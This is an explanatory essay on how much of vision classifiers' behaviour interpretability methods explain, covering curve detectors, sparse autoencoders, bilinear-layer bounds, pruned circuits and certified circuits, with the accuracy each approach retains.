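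A small Python program filled in the weights of the hand-set network described earlier according to these rules. Olah calls the result a "clean room" reimplementation of hundreds of neurons over five layers, built without copying the trained weights.

The published comparison on synthetic curves covered only tuning, or how strongly a neuron responds as its input varies. The paper does not report accuracy or loss for a classifier that uses the hand-written neurons.

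The copy also lacks the natural neurons' robustness to changes in colour and texture. Tests on these synthetic curves would not reveal this, but in a photograph, a curve might be the striped back of a cat against a patterned carpet. Perhaps some of the small weights that the explanation leaves out provide this robustness, but the comparison doesn't test that.

### How much performance would the copy recover?

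In *200 COP in MI*, part of a list of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability, Neel Nanda writes that the team inserted the hand-coded neurons and "(mostly)" recovered the original performance, but gives no number. Nanda, who specialises in language models, warns that the section may contain errors. One of the listed problems is to hand-code better curve detectors, perhaps including colour, and measure how much of the original performance they recover.

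The share that the copy recovers would depend heavily on the baseline. In an invented example, InceptionV1 is 70.0% accurate, falls to 69.0% with the ten curve detectors ablated, and reaches 69.7% with the copy in their place. The copy recovers (69.7 − 69.0) / (70.0 − 69.0), or 70%, if the baseline is the network with its curve detectors ablated. It recovers (69.7 − 0.1) / (70.0 − 0.1), or 99.6%, if the baseline is random guessing among 1,000 classes. The second figure mostly reflects the thousands of original neurons still in place, so only the first is much use for judging the copy.

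If ablating the curve detectors barely changed the accuracy, even the first figure would be uninformative, because a bad copy would score about as well as a good one. A researcher could then test only on photographs where the ablation changes the prediction, or compare logits instead of accuracy.

Nanda also suggests hand-coding other early circuits and applying causal scrubbing to the curve algorithm. Nanda thinks the causal scrubbing would take significant conceptual work, because precisely controlled inputs are much harder to create for images than for text.

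### The missing curve detectors

The ten curve neurons leave gaps in the circle of orientations where no neuron responds strongly. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the five early layers and tested the features on the same kind of synthetic curves. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, while others responded to orientations in the gaps. The network represents these orientations through combinations of neurons, so a neuron-by-neuron survey would miss them.

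The autoencoders also split mixed neurons into separate features. Besides the double-curve neuron described earlier, Gorton examined a neuron that responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. It seems to split into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one in the same orientation. Gorton presents these cases as examples and does not try to show systematically that they are typical.

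One could test how much the autoencoders' reconstruction error matters by feeding the reconstructed activations to the rest of the network and measuring its accuracy. Gorton reports neither this accuracy nor the size of the error, so it is unclear how much of early vision the features account for.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) rounded the final activations of DINOv3, a newer vision model, more and more coarsely and passed them to a fixed linear classifier. Classification was essentially unaffected until the error reached about 20% of the activations' variance. The same tolerance may not apply to autoencoders trained on InceptionV1. Rounding spreads its error fairly evenly, whereas an autoencoder could miss a rare feature entirely. An error in an early layer of InceptionV1 would also pass through many more layers before it reached the logits.

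Most positions in an image produce small activations, often because they show background, so Gorton trained the autoencoders on positions sampled in proportion to activation size. This saves computing power, but the resulting features mainly describe strong activations. The approximation could be much worse at the positions with small activations, which make up most of an image.

Gorton's first autoencoders also missed some features because they were trained on only one branch per layer. From the fourth layer on, InceptionV1 processes its input through parallel branches with different filter sizes, and Gorton initially assumed that each feature would stay within the branch best suited to it. In later autoencoders trained on the whole fifth layer, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch, and many features seemed to be spread across branches.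 The features found by the first autoencoders remain valid.

### The later layers

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended the search to the next five layers, which the 2020 count covered much less thoroughly. The autoencoders cover all branches of a layer together and keep exactly 32 features active at a time. In most of these layers, the features concentrated in the 5×5 branch involve animals, progressing from animals in particular poses or positions to particular species.

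Bozoukov also traced one small circuit. Features for left-facing and right-facing animals feed an animal-face feature in the next layer, which feeds features for fluffy white dog fur and dog legs. To find each connection, Bozoukov ablated the activation most closely related to a feature, looked for the activation in the next layer that changed most, and matched it to the most similar feature there. This method finds the largest effect and ignores the smaller ones, so it cannot measure what share of the later feature's input the circuit explains.

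The study gives examples of specialisation but no full catalogue of features or measure of accuracy. Bozoukov trained on only the ten positions with the largest activations in each image, a more selective sample than Gorton's. The results make the later layers seem easier to explain than they did in 2020, but they don't provide a new figure to replace the 24%.

### One curve feature or many?

Any new count would have to settle what to count, because rotated copies of a detector are separate neurons, but a person who understands one has mostly understood the others. Gorton's *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) automates the search for families of such copies. It trains a network to predict the fifth layer's activations for 32 versions of each image (16 rotations and their mirror images) from the activations for the original. Each learned feature therefore includes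 a record of how it changes under each rotation and reflection. Two features belong to the same family if rotating or reflecting one record makes it match the other.

The resulting clusters largely match the families that the circuits team had sorted by hand, which is some evidence that those families were more than convenient groupings. The records also reflect the symmetry of each shape. A line looks the same after half a turn, so a line feature's record repeats every half turn, while a curve feature's record repeats only after a full turn.

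Fel and colleagues, one of whom was lead author on *Curve Circuits*, go further and argue that the curve neurons and Gorton's curve features are all fragments of one object. An ordinary sparse autoencoder limits the number of active features, so it tends to cover a continuous range of orientations with many narrow features. Fel and colleagues instead group directions into blocks and limit the number of active blocks. One 16-dimensional block responded to curves of every orientation, and the position within the block indicated the angle.

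To see how the block encodes the angle, they rotated a synthetic curve through 360° and split the block's output m(θ) into waves:

m(θ) = m₀ + Σ (a_k cos kθ + b_k sin kθ), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here m₀ is the average output, and a_k and b_k are fixed lists of numbers. The k = 1 wave repeats once per full turn, so it distinguishes a curve from the same curve upside down, unlike the k = 2 wave, which repeats every half turn. The first three waves account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, or 89% in total. Noise of matching strength put only about 0.04% into each higher wave, so the second and third are very unlikely to be artefacts of the method.

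On this view, ten neurons, a larger set of autoencoder features and one block are three descriptions of the same part of the network, so a count could rise or fall without anyone understanding more of the computation. The neurons still matter for a circuit because the next layer's weights connect to them individually.

The block also reproduces the activations imperfectly. In the raw response to curves, the first wave accounts for 44% of the variance, the second for 26% and the third for 17%. In the block, the first wave accounts for 59%, so the block gives relatively less weight to the finer variation with angle. Fel and colleagues did not test whether InceptionV1's later layers use that variation, or how replacing the original activations with the block would change the classifier's accuracy.

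## How much accuracy survives in small image classifiers reduced to their readable parts?

Researchers have measured how much accuracy some much smaller networks keep when reduced to their readable parts, a figure that InceptionV1 lacks. They trained image classifiers with layers whose output splits exactly into a sum of simple terms, kept only the largest terms and measured the accuracy again. On handwritten digits, the classifiers kept almost all of their accuracy. Because the split is exact, one can also calculate the most that the discarded terms could change a score.

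### A layer that splits into patterns

ReLU makes weights hard to read because an input's effect on a neuron depends on whether the other inputs have pushed the total above zero. A *bilinear layer* avoids this by computing two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplying them together:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Here x is the list of d inputs, W and V are tables of learned weights, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. Each neuron's output is the product of two weighted sums of the inputs. Expanding that product gives a weighted sum of products of two inputs, x_i x_j.

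A class's score is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, so it is also a weighted sum of these products. The *interaction matrix* Q for the class lists the weights, one for each pair of inputs:

score(x) = Σ Q_ij x_i x_j

The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so replacing Q_ij and Q_ji with their average makes Q symmetric and leaves the score unchanged. Every symmetric matrix has an *eigendecomposition*, which consists of d perpendicular directions of length 1 (the eigenvectors v_1, …, v_d), each with its own number λ_i (the eigenvalue). In these directions, the score is

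score(x) = λ_1(v_1 · x)² + … + λ_d(v_d · x)²

Each term measures how closely the input matches the pattern v_i, squares the result and multiplies it by λ_i. Each term involves only one pattern, so a person can study the patterns separately.

For example, take two inputs and a single neuron that outputs x_1 x_2. The eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the score is ½ × (x_1 + x_2)²/2 − ½ × (x_1 − x_2)²/2. If the inputs are 3 and 1, this gives 4 − 1 = 3, the same as 3 × 1.

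### What the patterns look like

*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) tried this on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, which has clothes instead of digits. The network turns the pixels into 300 numbers, passes these through one bilinear layer and computes ten class scores. Each digit therefore has 300 eigenvectors, which can be mapped back to pixels and viewed as pictures.

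Many of the leading patterns for 0, 2, 3 and 6 look like the whole digit, while those for 4 and 5 emphasise parts of it. On Fashion-MNIST, the patterns detect details such as the neck of a shirt or the gap between trouser legs. A longer study later that year, *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024), describes the patterns for 5 in more detail. The two with the largest positive eigenvalues detect the top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom of the digit. Patterns with negative eigenvalues lower the score and generally detect signs of a different digit, such as an upward curve where a 5 should have its top stroke. Top patterns were also very similar across training runs, so they don't seem to be accidents of one run.

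Some patterns make sense only together. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, the largest positive pattern for the digit 1 responds most strongly to images of 4s. The largest negative pattern responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, which 4s have, so the two probably cancel on 4s. Keeping only the positive pattern would produce a detector for 1s that also responds to 4s.

### How much accuracy the largest terms keep

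The network in *Weight-based Decomposition* lost less than 1% of accuracy when it kept only the ten largest of 300 terms for each digit. The loss shrank roughly exponentially as the number of terms grew. In the longer study, Pearce and colleagues report a loss of 0.01% with "only a handful" of eigenvectors, which would be one image in a test set of 10,000.

Part of this difference may come from training. Both studies used weight decay, which penalises large weights, but the longer study set it twice as high. That study found that weight decay can shrink the long tail of unimportant eigenvalues to zero. The two studies also added noise in different places during training. A researcher can therefore make the residual smaller by training the network differently. This is useful for building readable networks, but it means that neither figure is strong evidence about networks trained in the usual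 way.

The larger loss, from 98% accuracy to just over 97%, raises the number of errors by nearly half, because the full network was wrong on only about 2% of images. Both studies measured accuracy, not agreement with the full network.

The choice of ablation matters less here than in most circuit studies. Dropping a term sets it to zero, but no later layer receives an unfamiliar value because the terms add up directly to the class score. Replacing each dropped term with its average instead would only add a constant to each class's score.

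### The most that the discarded terms can do

Pearce and colleagues suggest that one could plausibly prove bounds from the weights left out of a circuit, though they don't derive one. For a single bilinear layer it takes only a few steps. Sort the eigenvalues by size, ignoring their signs, and keep the first k terms. The residual for one class is the sum of the rest:

r(x) = λ_{k+1}(v_{k+1} · x)² + … + λ_d(v_d · x)²

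None of these eigenvalues is larger in size than λ_{k+1}, so

|r(x)| ≤ |λ_{k+1}| × ((v_{k+1} · x)² + … + (v_d · x)²)

The eigenvectors are perpendicular and have length 1. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares for all d of them add up to ‖x‖², the squared length of the input, so the discarded ones can't add up to more than that:

|r(x)| ≤ |λ_{k+1}| × ‖x‖²

In the worst case, restoring the discarded terms lowers the top class's score by its full bound and raises another class's score by that class's full bound. The prediction therefore cannot change if the truncated network's top class leads every other class by more than the sum of the two classes' bounds.

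As an invented example, suppose ten terms are kept and the eleventh eigenvalue has size 0.20 for the digit 3 and 0.25 for the digit 8. Suppose also that the input, which is the list of 300 numbers rather than the raw pixels, has a squared length of 4. The discarded terms can then change the score for 3 by at most 0.8 and the score for 8 by at most 1.0, so they can change the margin between the two scores by at most 1.8. If the truncated network gives 3 a score of 5.0 and 8 a score of 2.5, the margin is 2.5, and the discarded terms cannot make 8 overtake 3. If the scores are 3.9 and 2.7, the margin is only 1.2, so the bound does not rule out a different prediction, although the prediction may well stay the same.

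The bound is loose for most inputs because only an input that lies entirely along the eleventh eigenvector can reach it. Suppose instead that the input is spread evenly over all 300 directions, so each squared match is 4/300, or about 0.013. Even if all 290 discarded eigenvalues for the digit 3 had size 0.20, with random signs, their contributions would typically add up to about 0.20 × √290 × 0.013, or 0.05, compared with the bound of 0.8. This is one reason a network can lose almost no accuracy on test images while the bound fails to guarantee many of its predictions. Neither study reports how many MNIST images would pass the test.

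It's easy to do better for a particular image. An input that lies entirely along a discarded direction matches none of the kept patterns, whereas a recognisable digit should match several. One can subtract the part of the squared length that the kept patterns account for:

|r(x)| ≤ |λ_{k+1}| × (‖x‖² − (v_1 · x)² − … − (v_k · x)²)

In the example with a margin of 1.2, suppose the kept patterns account for 2.4 of the squared length for the digit 3 and 1.6 for the digit 8. The bounds fall to 0.20 × 1.6 = 0.32 and 0.25 × 2.4 = 0.60. Their sum, 0.92, is less than the margin, so the prediction is now guaranteed too.

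Another improvement is to subtract one class's discarded matrix from the other's and find the largest eigenvalue of the result. This gives the exact worst case for the pair among all inputs of a given length, because it no longer assumes that one input can be the worst for both classes. But a guarantee for every image in some region, like those researchers seek for ordinary ReLU networks, also requires finding the smallest margin in that region.

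Inputs far outside the test set can matter in practice. Pearce and colleagues built masks directly from the eigenvectors. Adding these masks to images made the network mistake other digits for a chosen one. For a network trained without added noise, it was enough to alter pixels near the edge of the image that are active in less than 1% of samples. The masks exploited leading patterns, not discarded ones, but they show that a classifier can depend on directions that ordinary test images hardly use.

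### Three layers and photographs of house numbers

Stacking bilinear layers makes the decomposition much larger. In a two-layer network, each of a digit's 300 second-layer eigenvectors has 300 first-layer eigenvectors of its own, or 90,000 in all. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing them. At each point between layers, its method finds the directions that contribute most to the weights of the whole network, then removes the weakest.

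A three-layer network called a χ-net reached 85.4% accuracy on greyscale versions of the house-number photographs in the SVHN dataset, compared with 87.3% for a similar ReLU network and 23% for a purely linear one. It lost no accuracy when about 70% of its internal dimensions were removed, and only a little when about 90% were removed.

The analysis had to consider the whole network to find a small number of dimensions. When each layer was analysed separately, the effective number of dimensions at the four points between layers ranged from 83 to 229. Taking the rest of the network into account reduced this to between 2 and 13. The first two layers were nearly linear, since about 90% of their weight (measured by the overall size of the interaction matrices) lay in interactions with a constant input. Most of the multiplication between features seems to happen in the last layer.

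The removed dimensions may still do something. The loss dipped after about 90% of dimensions were removed, and Dooms and colleagues aren't sure why. One hypothesis is that the network has a core that generalises and a long tail of spurious correlations, so that removing part of the tail would upset the balance but removing all of it would help. Small terms can also change the predicted class when two scores are close. In one image of a 3 that resembles a 9, the most influential feature favoured 9, but a long tail of negative features lowered the score for 9 until 3 came out slightly ahead. An explanation that kept only the top feature would probably give the wrong answer.

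Dooms and colleagues also prove a bound on the change in the weights. If each truncation removes a small enough part, the whole network's weights change by at most a chosen fraction ε of their overall size. They leave a bound on the loss for future work. One can derive a crude bound on the scores, but each layer doubles the number of copies of the input that the network multiplies together. After three layers, the bound therefore grows with the eighth power of the input's length, so doubling the length makes it 256 times larger.

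### Few terms are not always clear terms

All these experiments keep the largest terms or dimensions, whether or not anyone can explain them. The evidence that these terms are readable comes mostly from people looking at pictures of the patterns, and Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that the negative ones are less intuitive.

The decomposition can also mix features that a person would keep apart. One eigenvector for the digit 1 seems to represent 1s slanting one way with its positive part and those slanting another way with its negative part, since squaring the match treats both alike. Eigenvectors must also be perpendicular, even though the features a network uses may not be. *Weight-based Decomposition* notes that one feature might then be split across several eigenvectors.

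In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) formally divide the length of an explanation into the length needed to describe a network's parts and the length needed to relate those parts to human concepts. Compressing the network improves the explanation only if it shortens the first by more than it lengthens the second. Truncating a digit classifier to ten terms per class clearly shortens the first, but nobody has measured the second, which depends on who is interpreting the network.

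### A puzzle with a known answer

A better test of understanding is to work out a rule that someone else has hidden in a network. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper invented a rule that sorts MNIST images into two classes and trained a small convolutional network on its labels. The network classified 95.58% of test images correctly. Casper challenged others to recover the rule from the network, partly because interpretability researchers had usually chosen their own tasks. One of his hints was a picture of a 1.

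Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, reduced the activations of the last hidden layer, which has 200 neurons, to two dimensions. The images formed a V, with one class at the corner and the other along the two arms. They then generated the images that most strongly activated each neuron. Many looked like a 1, and others looked like its negative, with light and dark swapped. The 1 shown in the hint lay at the far end of one arm, and its negative matched the direction of the other. The network puts an image in one class if it is similar enough to that particular 1 or its negative, and in the other class otherwise. Casper confirmed the solution, and his follow-up, *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, lists the puzzle as solved.

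Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's version of the rule gave the same label as the network on 96.2% of images. They think the remaining disagreements are plausibly the network's own errors. If so, they found the rule that Casper used, but it can't explain the network's mistakes.

They also tested their account of the neurons, in which 48 detect the 1, 31 detect its negative and 121 do nothing useful. Zero ablation was misleading because the detectors for the negative normally rest below zero, so setting them to zero made the network put almost every image in the first class. The researchers then set neurons to their lowest activation instead. On images that resembled the negative, removing the detectors for the negative this way reduced performance to chance, while removing the detectors for the 1 made little difference. Causal scrubbing preserved 93% to 94% of the network's labels. Guessing would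 match about half of them, so the account recovers around 87% of the agreement above chance. This is a strong result for this test, but about 6% of the network's labels remain unexplained.

Pearce and colleagues later recovered the rule from weights alone, without the dataset or the hint. Their method doesn't work on Casper's network, so they trained a bilinear one on the same task. Subtracting one class's interaction matrix from the other's gave a matrix with one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector looked like the target 1. Because the network squares the match between the image and this eigenvector, the term responds to both the 1 and its negative, and a learned constant supplies the threshold. This term was enough to do the task. Two smaller terms seemed to fit quirks of the training images and disappeared under stronger regularisation.

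This result is impressive, but the puzzle suited the method unusually well because the hidden rule requires almost exactly a squared match. Pearce and colleagues also knew the answer in advance. The two networks follow the rule in different ways, one with two groups of neurons and the other with a single pattern, so reading the bilinear network doesn't explain the 6% left over in Casper's.

### Towards harder images

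The χ-net was about two points less accurate than its ReLU counterpart. An existing ReLU network cannot be converted exactly into a bilinear one. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that layers with a nonlinear activation have no equivalent of the interaction matrix, and that getting a bilinear layer means training from scratch. Pearce and colleagues, however, turned a language model's existing layers into bilinear ones by further training, with a small increase in loss, but those layers already multiplied two weighted sums. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes an activation meant to close the remaining performance gap while keeping the weights readable.

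Bilinear layers can also be convolutional. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) trained an agent to navigate mazes from images. Keeping one eigenvector for each action in the final layer preserved a success rate of nearly 100%. They also recovered full performance with two eigenvectors for each channel, but a single bilinear channel has at most two non-zero eigenvalues, like the two-input example above, so keeping two discards nothing. Success rate is also an insensitive measure, since the agent could still solve the mazes, more slowly, after the researchers removed its whole last convolutional layer.

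In *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026), Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues planted a backdoor in a one-layer SVHN classifier, which learned to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the corner. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images remained at 81%. Comparing outputs on clean images showed little sign of the change. Comparing weights, with a formula that gives the networks' average similarity over all random inputs from a bell-curve distribution, detected it without any examples of the trigger. The signal was stronger when the researchers used only the weights for the digit 9.

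The same formula could compare a truncated network with the original, and a perfect score would prove that the two compute the same function, up to a constant factor. A score slightly below perfect would not guarantee that they behave alike on any particular image, because the formula averages over inputs, most of which look like static.

These successors still use small networks and simple images, but larger networks may be feasible. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) reports networks with up to about 60 million parameters that use multiplication in place of activation functions. They match or beat comparable standard models on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs. In 2025 the χ-net researchers wrote on their website, CompInterp, that they were extending their methods to convolutional networks and transformers. Apparently nobody has yet published a truncation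 curve for an ImageNet classifier that uses multiplication in this way.

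## How much accuracy survives in ImageNet classifiers cut down to circuits?

Most circuit studies of ImageNet classifiers cover one class, or even one photograph, instead of the choice among all 1,000 classes. Researchers look for the parts of the network that matter for that class or photograph and delete the rest. On this narrower task, a circuit with a small fraction of the connections often matches the full network, and some circuits score well above it. A score above 100% of the full network's means that the residual changes many of the network's answers. It may also mean that the circuit names its class too often, which most published tests would not detect.

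### Pruning AlexNet to one category

The pruning approach started with single channels. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) looked for small sets of *kernels* that preserve one channel's responses. A kernel is the block of weights linking one channel to one channel in the next layer. They scored each kernel by multiplying each activation it produces by the rate at which the target channel changes with that activation, then averaging the absolute values of the products. They summed these scores over 2,000 images and set the lowest-scoring kernels to zero, without retraining the others.

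One channel in the third layer of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, depends on 12,864 kernels. A circuit of just 13 of these kernels produced activations that closely tracked the original's. Other channels deteriorated quickly under pruning, so this example is not typical. Hamblin and colleagues measured success by correlation, which ignores scale. A circuit whose output is always half the original's would get a perfect score, even though later layers would receive the wrong values.

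In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) pruned AlexNet to a circuit for each of its 1,000 output units and measured the circuits' accuracy. The median circuit needed 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the unpruned network's accuracy.

That score is *circuit substitution accuracy*, which is explained in more detail in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks* (Andrade and Konkle, 2025). They substitute the pruned network's logit for the one category into the full network's 1,000 logits. They add a constant to the substituted logit, chosen to maximise the score, because pruning can shift the logit's overall level. The score is the share of the category's images that the network then classifies correctly, minus the share of other images that it assigns to the category. Because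 the other 999 logits come from the intact network, this test measures the residual in only one entry of r(x).

Andrade and Konkle's circuits averaged 47.5% accuracy on new images, which is 90.9% of the unpruned network's 52.3%. These circuits seem to have been much larger, with an average sparsity of 45.3%. Sparsity here probably means the share of connections kept, since Hamblin and colleagues use the word that way.

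In the first study, the score unexpectedly rose at first as connections were removed. It peaked at a median of 188% of the unpruned baseline, with a median of 13.3% of connections left. No score can exceed 100%, so at least half of the categories must have started at about 53% or below. Andrade and colleagues hypothesise that the full network uses inhibition to settle competition between interfering pathways, and that pruning removes some of this inhibition.

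The pruning rule may have exaggerated the gain in accuracy. Andrade and Konkle describe an importance score that keeps its sign, unlike the one Hamblin and colleagues used, so pruning would first remove the connections that lower the category's logit the most. *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits* (Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez, 2026) instead prunes positive and negative connections separately to keep the two in balance. The resulting circuits use 6% of the network and are only 2% more accurate than the unpruned version. A much smaller gain would be expected if the earlier method had removed too much inhibition, though the two studies may not report accuracy at comparable points.

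### Edges in vision transformers

Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD), a method by Żukowska and colleagues, finds circuits in vision transformers by testing edges one at a time. It replaces the value an edge carries with the value from the inpainted copy of the photograph. If the logit difference barely changes, it leaves the edge out of the circuit.

In ViT-B, a standard vision transformer trained on ImageNet, Vi-CD found circuits that classified images of their own class almost perfectly with fewer than 10% of the edges. EAP-IG, the strongest competing method, needed roughly ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy. It estimates each edge's effect from gradients instead of testing it directly. Vi-CD also found small, accurate circuits in OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

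These accuracies partly reflect how the researchers chose the circuits and photographs. They set a pruning threshold for each class to retain over 80% of performance, and they used only photographs that the full model classifies correctly. The full model's accuracy is therefore 100%.

An edge is also a coarse unit. ViT-B has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. Counting the permitted connections in Vi-CD's graph gives about 2,000 edges, so a circuit with 10% of them has about 200. A component with even one edge in the circuit keeps all of its weights, so deleting 90% of the edges could leave most of the network's about 86 million weights in place and unexplained.

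The circuits seem to matter for the model's behaviour. Żukowska and colleagues extracted circuits through which large text written on a photograph misleads OpenCLIP, then suppressed the signal that the text adds along their edges. The success rate of these attacks fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Doing the same to as many edges outside the circuits did not reduce the attacks' success until the model's performance had badly deteriorated.

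### Circuits made of features

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues, builds circuits from sparse autoencoder features in the residual stream at each layer. For each photograph, it selects the k features in the last layer that most affect the target class's logit, then the k features in the previous layer that most affect those, and so on back to the first layer.

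The researchers tested the circuits with median ablation on 1,500 ImageNet photographs in three models: a ViT trained on ImageNet labels, DINOv2 trained on unlabelled images, and CLIP trained on captioned images.

| Score | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Faithfulness, random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| One minus completeness | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
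| One minus completeness, random features | 78.1% | 90.1% | 84.4% |
| Causality | 54.5% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Causality, random features | 35.6% | 33.9% | 31.1% |

A circuit's faithfulness is the share it recovers of the difference between the target class's logit and the average logit of all classes. The circuits score far higher than random features. They also score higher than circuits of ordinary neurons found by the same search, which score 61.4% on ViT and 32.4% on CLIP.

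The completeness scores are less impressive than they look. Removing the circuit lowers performance by more than 99%, but removing random features also lowers it by 78% to 90%.

Kim and colleagues measure causality, a newer metric, by ablating the circuit's features in one layer and recording how much the activation of its features in later layers drops on average. It drops by only a little over half. The rest of the activation must come from elsewhere, perhaps through features outside the circuit. I take this as the most direct sign in the table that the circuits are missing part of the computation.

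Each score also covers a range of circuit sizes, because Kim and colleagues compute it as the area under a curve that runs from circuits with no features to circuits with as many as a whole layer has. If the horizontal axis is the share of features kept, circuits with more than half of the features contribute half of the area. The circuits they draw keep only three features per layer, near the bottom of the range, so the 94.1% score does not measure the faithfulness of those small circuits. One drawing goes from green patches to round shapes to a feature specific to Granny Smith apples.

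Some of a circuit's faithfulness may also come from computation that nobody has interpreted. The autoencoders leave up to 15% of the variation in the activations unaccounted for. The method treats this reconstruction error as one more node, which the search can select for a circuit like any feature. One published circuit, for a feature that responds to the left side of objects, includes such an error node.

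### Certifying which channels belong

Żukowska and colleagues found that circuits for the same class became more alike as they used more example images, from 8 up to 128. With few examples, then, a circuit may reflect the particular photographs chosen. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this by keeping only the components that would stay in the circuit if the examples changed slightly. Their method works with any search algorithm:

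1. Start with a set of example images of one class. For ImageNet, they use 50.
2. Delete each image at random with probability p, and run the search on those that remain. With p = 0.6, about 20 images remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, and count how often each component makes it into the circuit.
4. Certify a component as *in* if its share of the votes is reliably above a threshold τ, and as *out* if the share of votes against it is. Otherwise *abstain*, which also leaves the component out of the final circuit.

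With τ = 0.95, a channel needs to appear in more than 95% of the circuits, with some allowance for sampling error. The certificate then covers any change of up to r images, where adding, removing or swapping one image counts as one change:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

This follows from a short argument. Suppose someone adds an image to the set. With probability p, the random deletion removes it again, and the search sees only images from the original set. The new image can therefore change a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − p. For r changes the limit is 1 − pʳ, since the deletion removes all the changed images with probability pʳ. A component that starts with a share of at least τ keeps its majority if

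τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5, or pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ.

Taking logarithms gives the formula. For p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, log 0.55 / log 0.6 is 1.17, so the ImageNet certificates cover a change of one image. Setting p to 0.99 raises r to 59, but only one image in a hundred remains after each deletion. This setting worked well with 1,000 images, but with 50 it leaves too few for the search.

According to the paper's theorem, a certified component keeps its status after any such change, but the proof establishes only that it keeps its majority. In the ImageNet setting, one new image could in principle lower a channel's share from 95% to 55%. The channel would keep its majority but fall below the 95% threshold, so it could move from "in" to "abstain" and drop out of the circuit.

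Whichever version one uses, the certificate concerns which components belong to the circuit. It says nothing about the size of the residual. (Guarantees about the circuit's output over a region of images are a different kind of result, which a later section covers.)

Anani and colleagues tested circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50. They treated the 3,840 output channels of its four stages as components and set those outside the circuit to zero. The baseline is a single run of the same search without certification. The last column of the table follows from the accuracies. If the circuit is right on 95% of images and the full network on 78%, they must disagree on at least 17%.

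| Test images | Full network | Baseline circuit | Certified circuit | Minimum disagreement, certified circuit and full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 17% |
| ImageNet-C (blurred) | 57% | 72% | 92% | 35% |
| OOD-CV (unusual contexts and poses) | 20% | 73% | 93% | 73% |
| ImageNet-A (chosen to fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% | 87% |
| ImageNet-O (objects outside the 1,000 classes) | 81% | 93% | 98% | 17% |

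Each reported circuit accuracy is the highest across a range of circuit sizes. On ImageNet, the certified circuits were most accurate with 34% of the channels, and the baseline circuits with 70%. The researchers tested the ImageNet circuits on the same 50 images per class that they used to find them, which may inflate the accuracy of both types.

The improvement from 83% to 95% also depends on ranking channels by their relevance to the class, a gradient-based measure. With two other ranking methods, certification added only one or two points on ImageNet. On a vision transformer, the certified and baseline circuits' best accuracies differed by at most about two points.

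### How a circuit can beat the full network

A classifier can recognise a crocodile and still answer "lizard" because the lizard logit is slightly higher. Deleting the channels that support "lizard" corrects the mistake. The cost appears on photographs of lizards, as in this invented example:

| | Crocodile | Lizard | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crocodile photograph, full network | 5.0 | 5.6 | lizard |
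| Crocodile photograph, circuit | 4.5 | 1.0 | crocodile |
| Lizard photograph, full network | 3.0 | 6.0 | lizard |
| Lizard photograph, circuit | 2.8 | 1.2 | crocodile |

The circuit and the full network each classify one photograph correctly. But if the test contains only crocodiles, the circuit scores 100% and the full network scores 0%. A network that answered "crocodile" to every image would also score 100% on that test.

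Removing competing evidence from the photograph can have a similar effect. In *EXP-CAM*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) kept about 5% of the pixels in a photograph of an Entlebucher dog and blacked out the rest, and ResNet-18's confidence in the breed rose from 0.26 to 0.53. The rise is not very surprising, because they had optimised the choice of pixels partly to preserve that answer.

The *Certified Circuits* accuracies come only from images assigned to the circuit's own class, so they don't penalise false positives. The ImageNet-O result suggests that this matters. The paper describes those images as showing objects that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, so a circuit that scores 98% on them is apparently predicting its class for images that don't contain it. The full network also does this, but less often (81%).

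Anani and colleagues instead argue that the accuracies are higher because certification removes channels that respond to spurious cues. Their pictures give this some support. For the class "digital watch", the certified channels respond to watch faces and dials, while many of the abstaining ones respond to hands and wrists. Both explanations could be partly right. Running each circuit on photographs of the other 99 classes would help to distinguish them, since a circuit that had lost only spurious cues should rarely classify a lizard as a crocodile.

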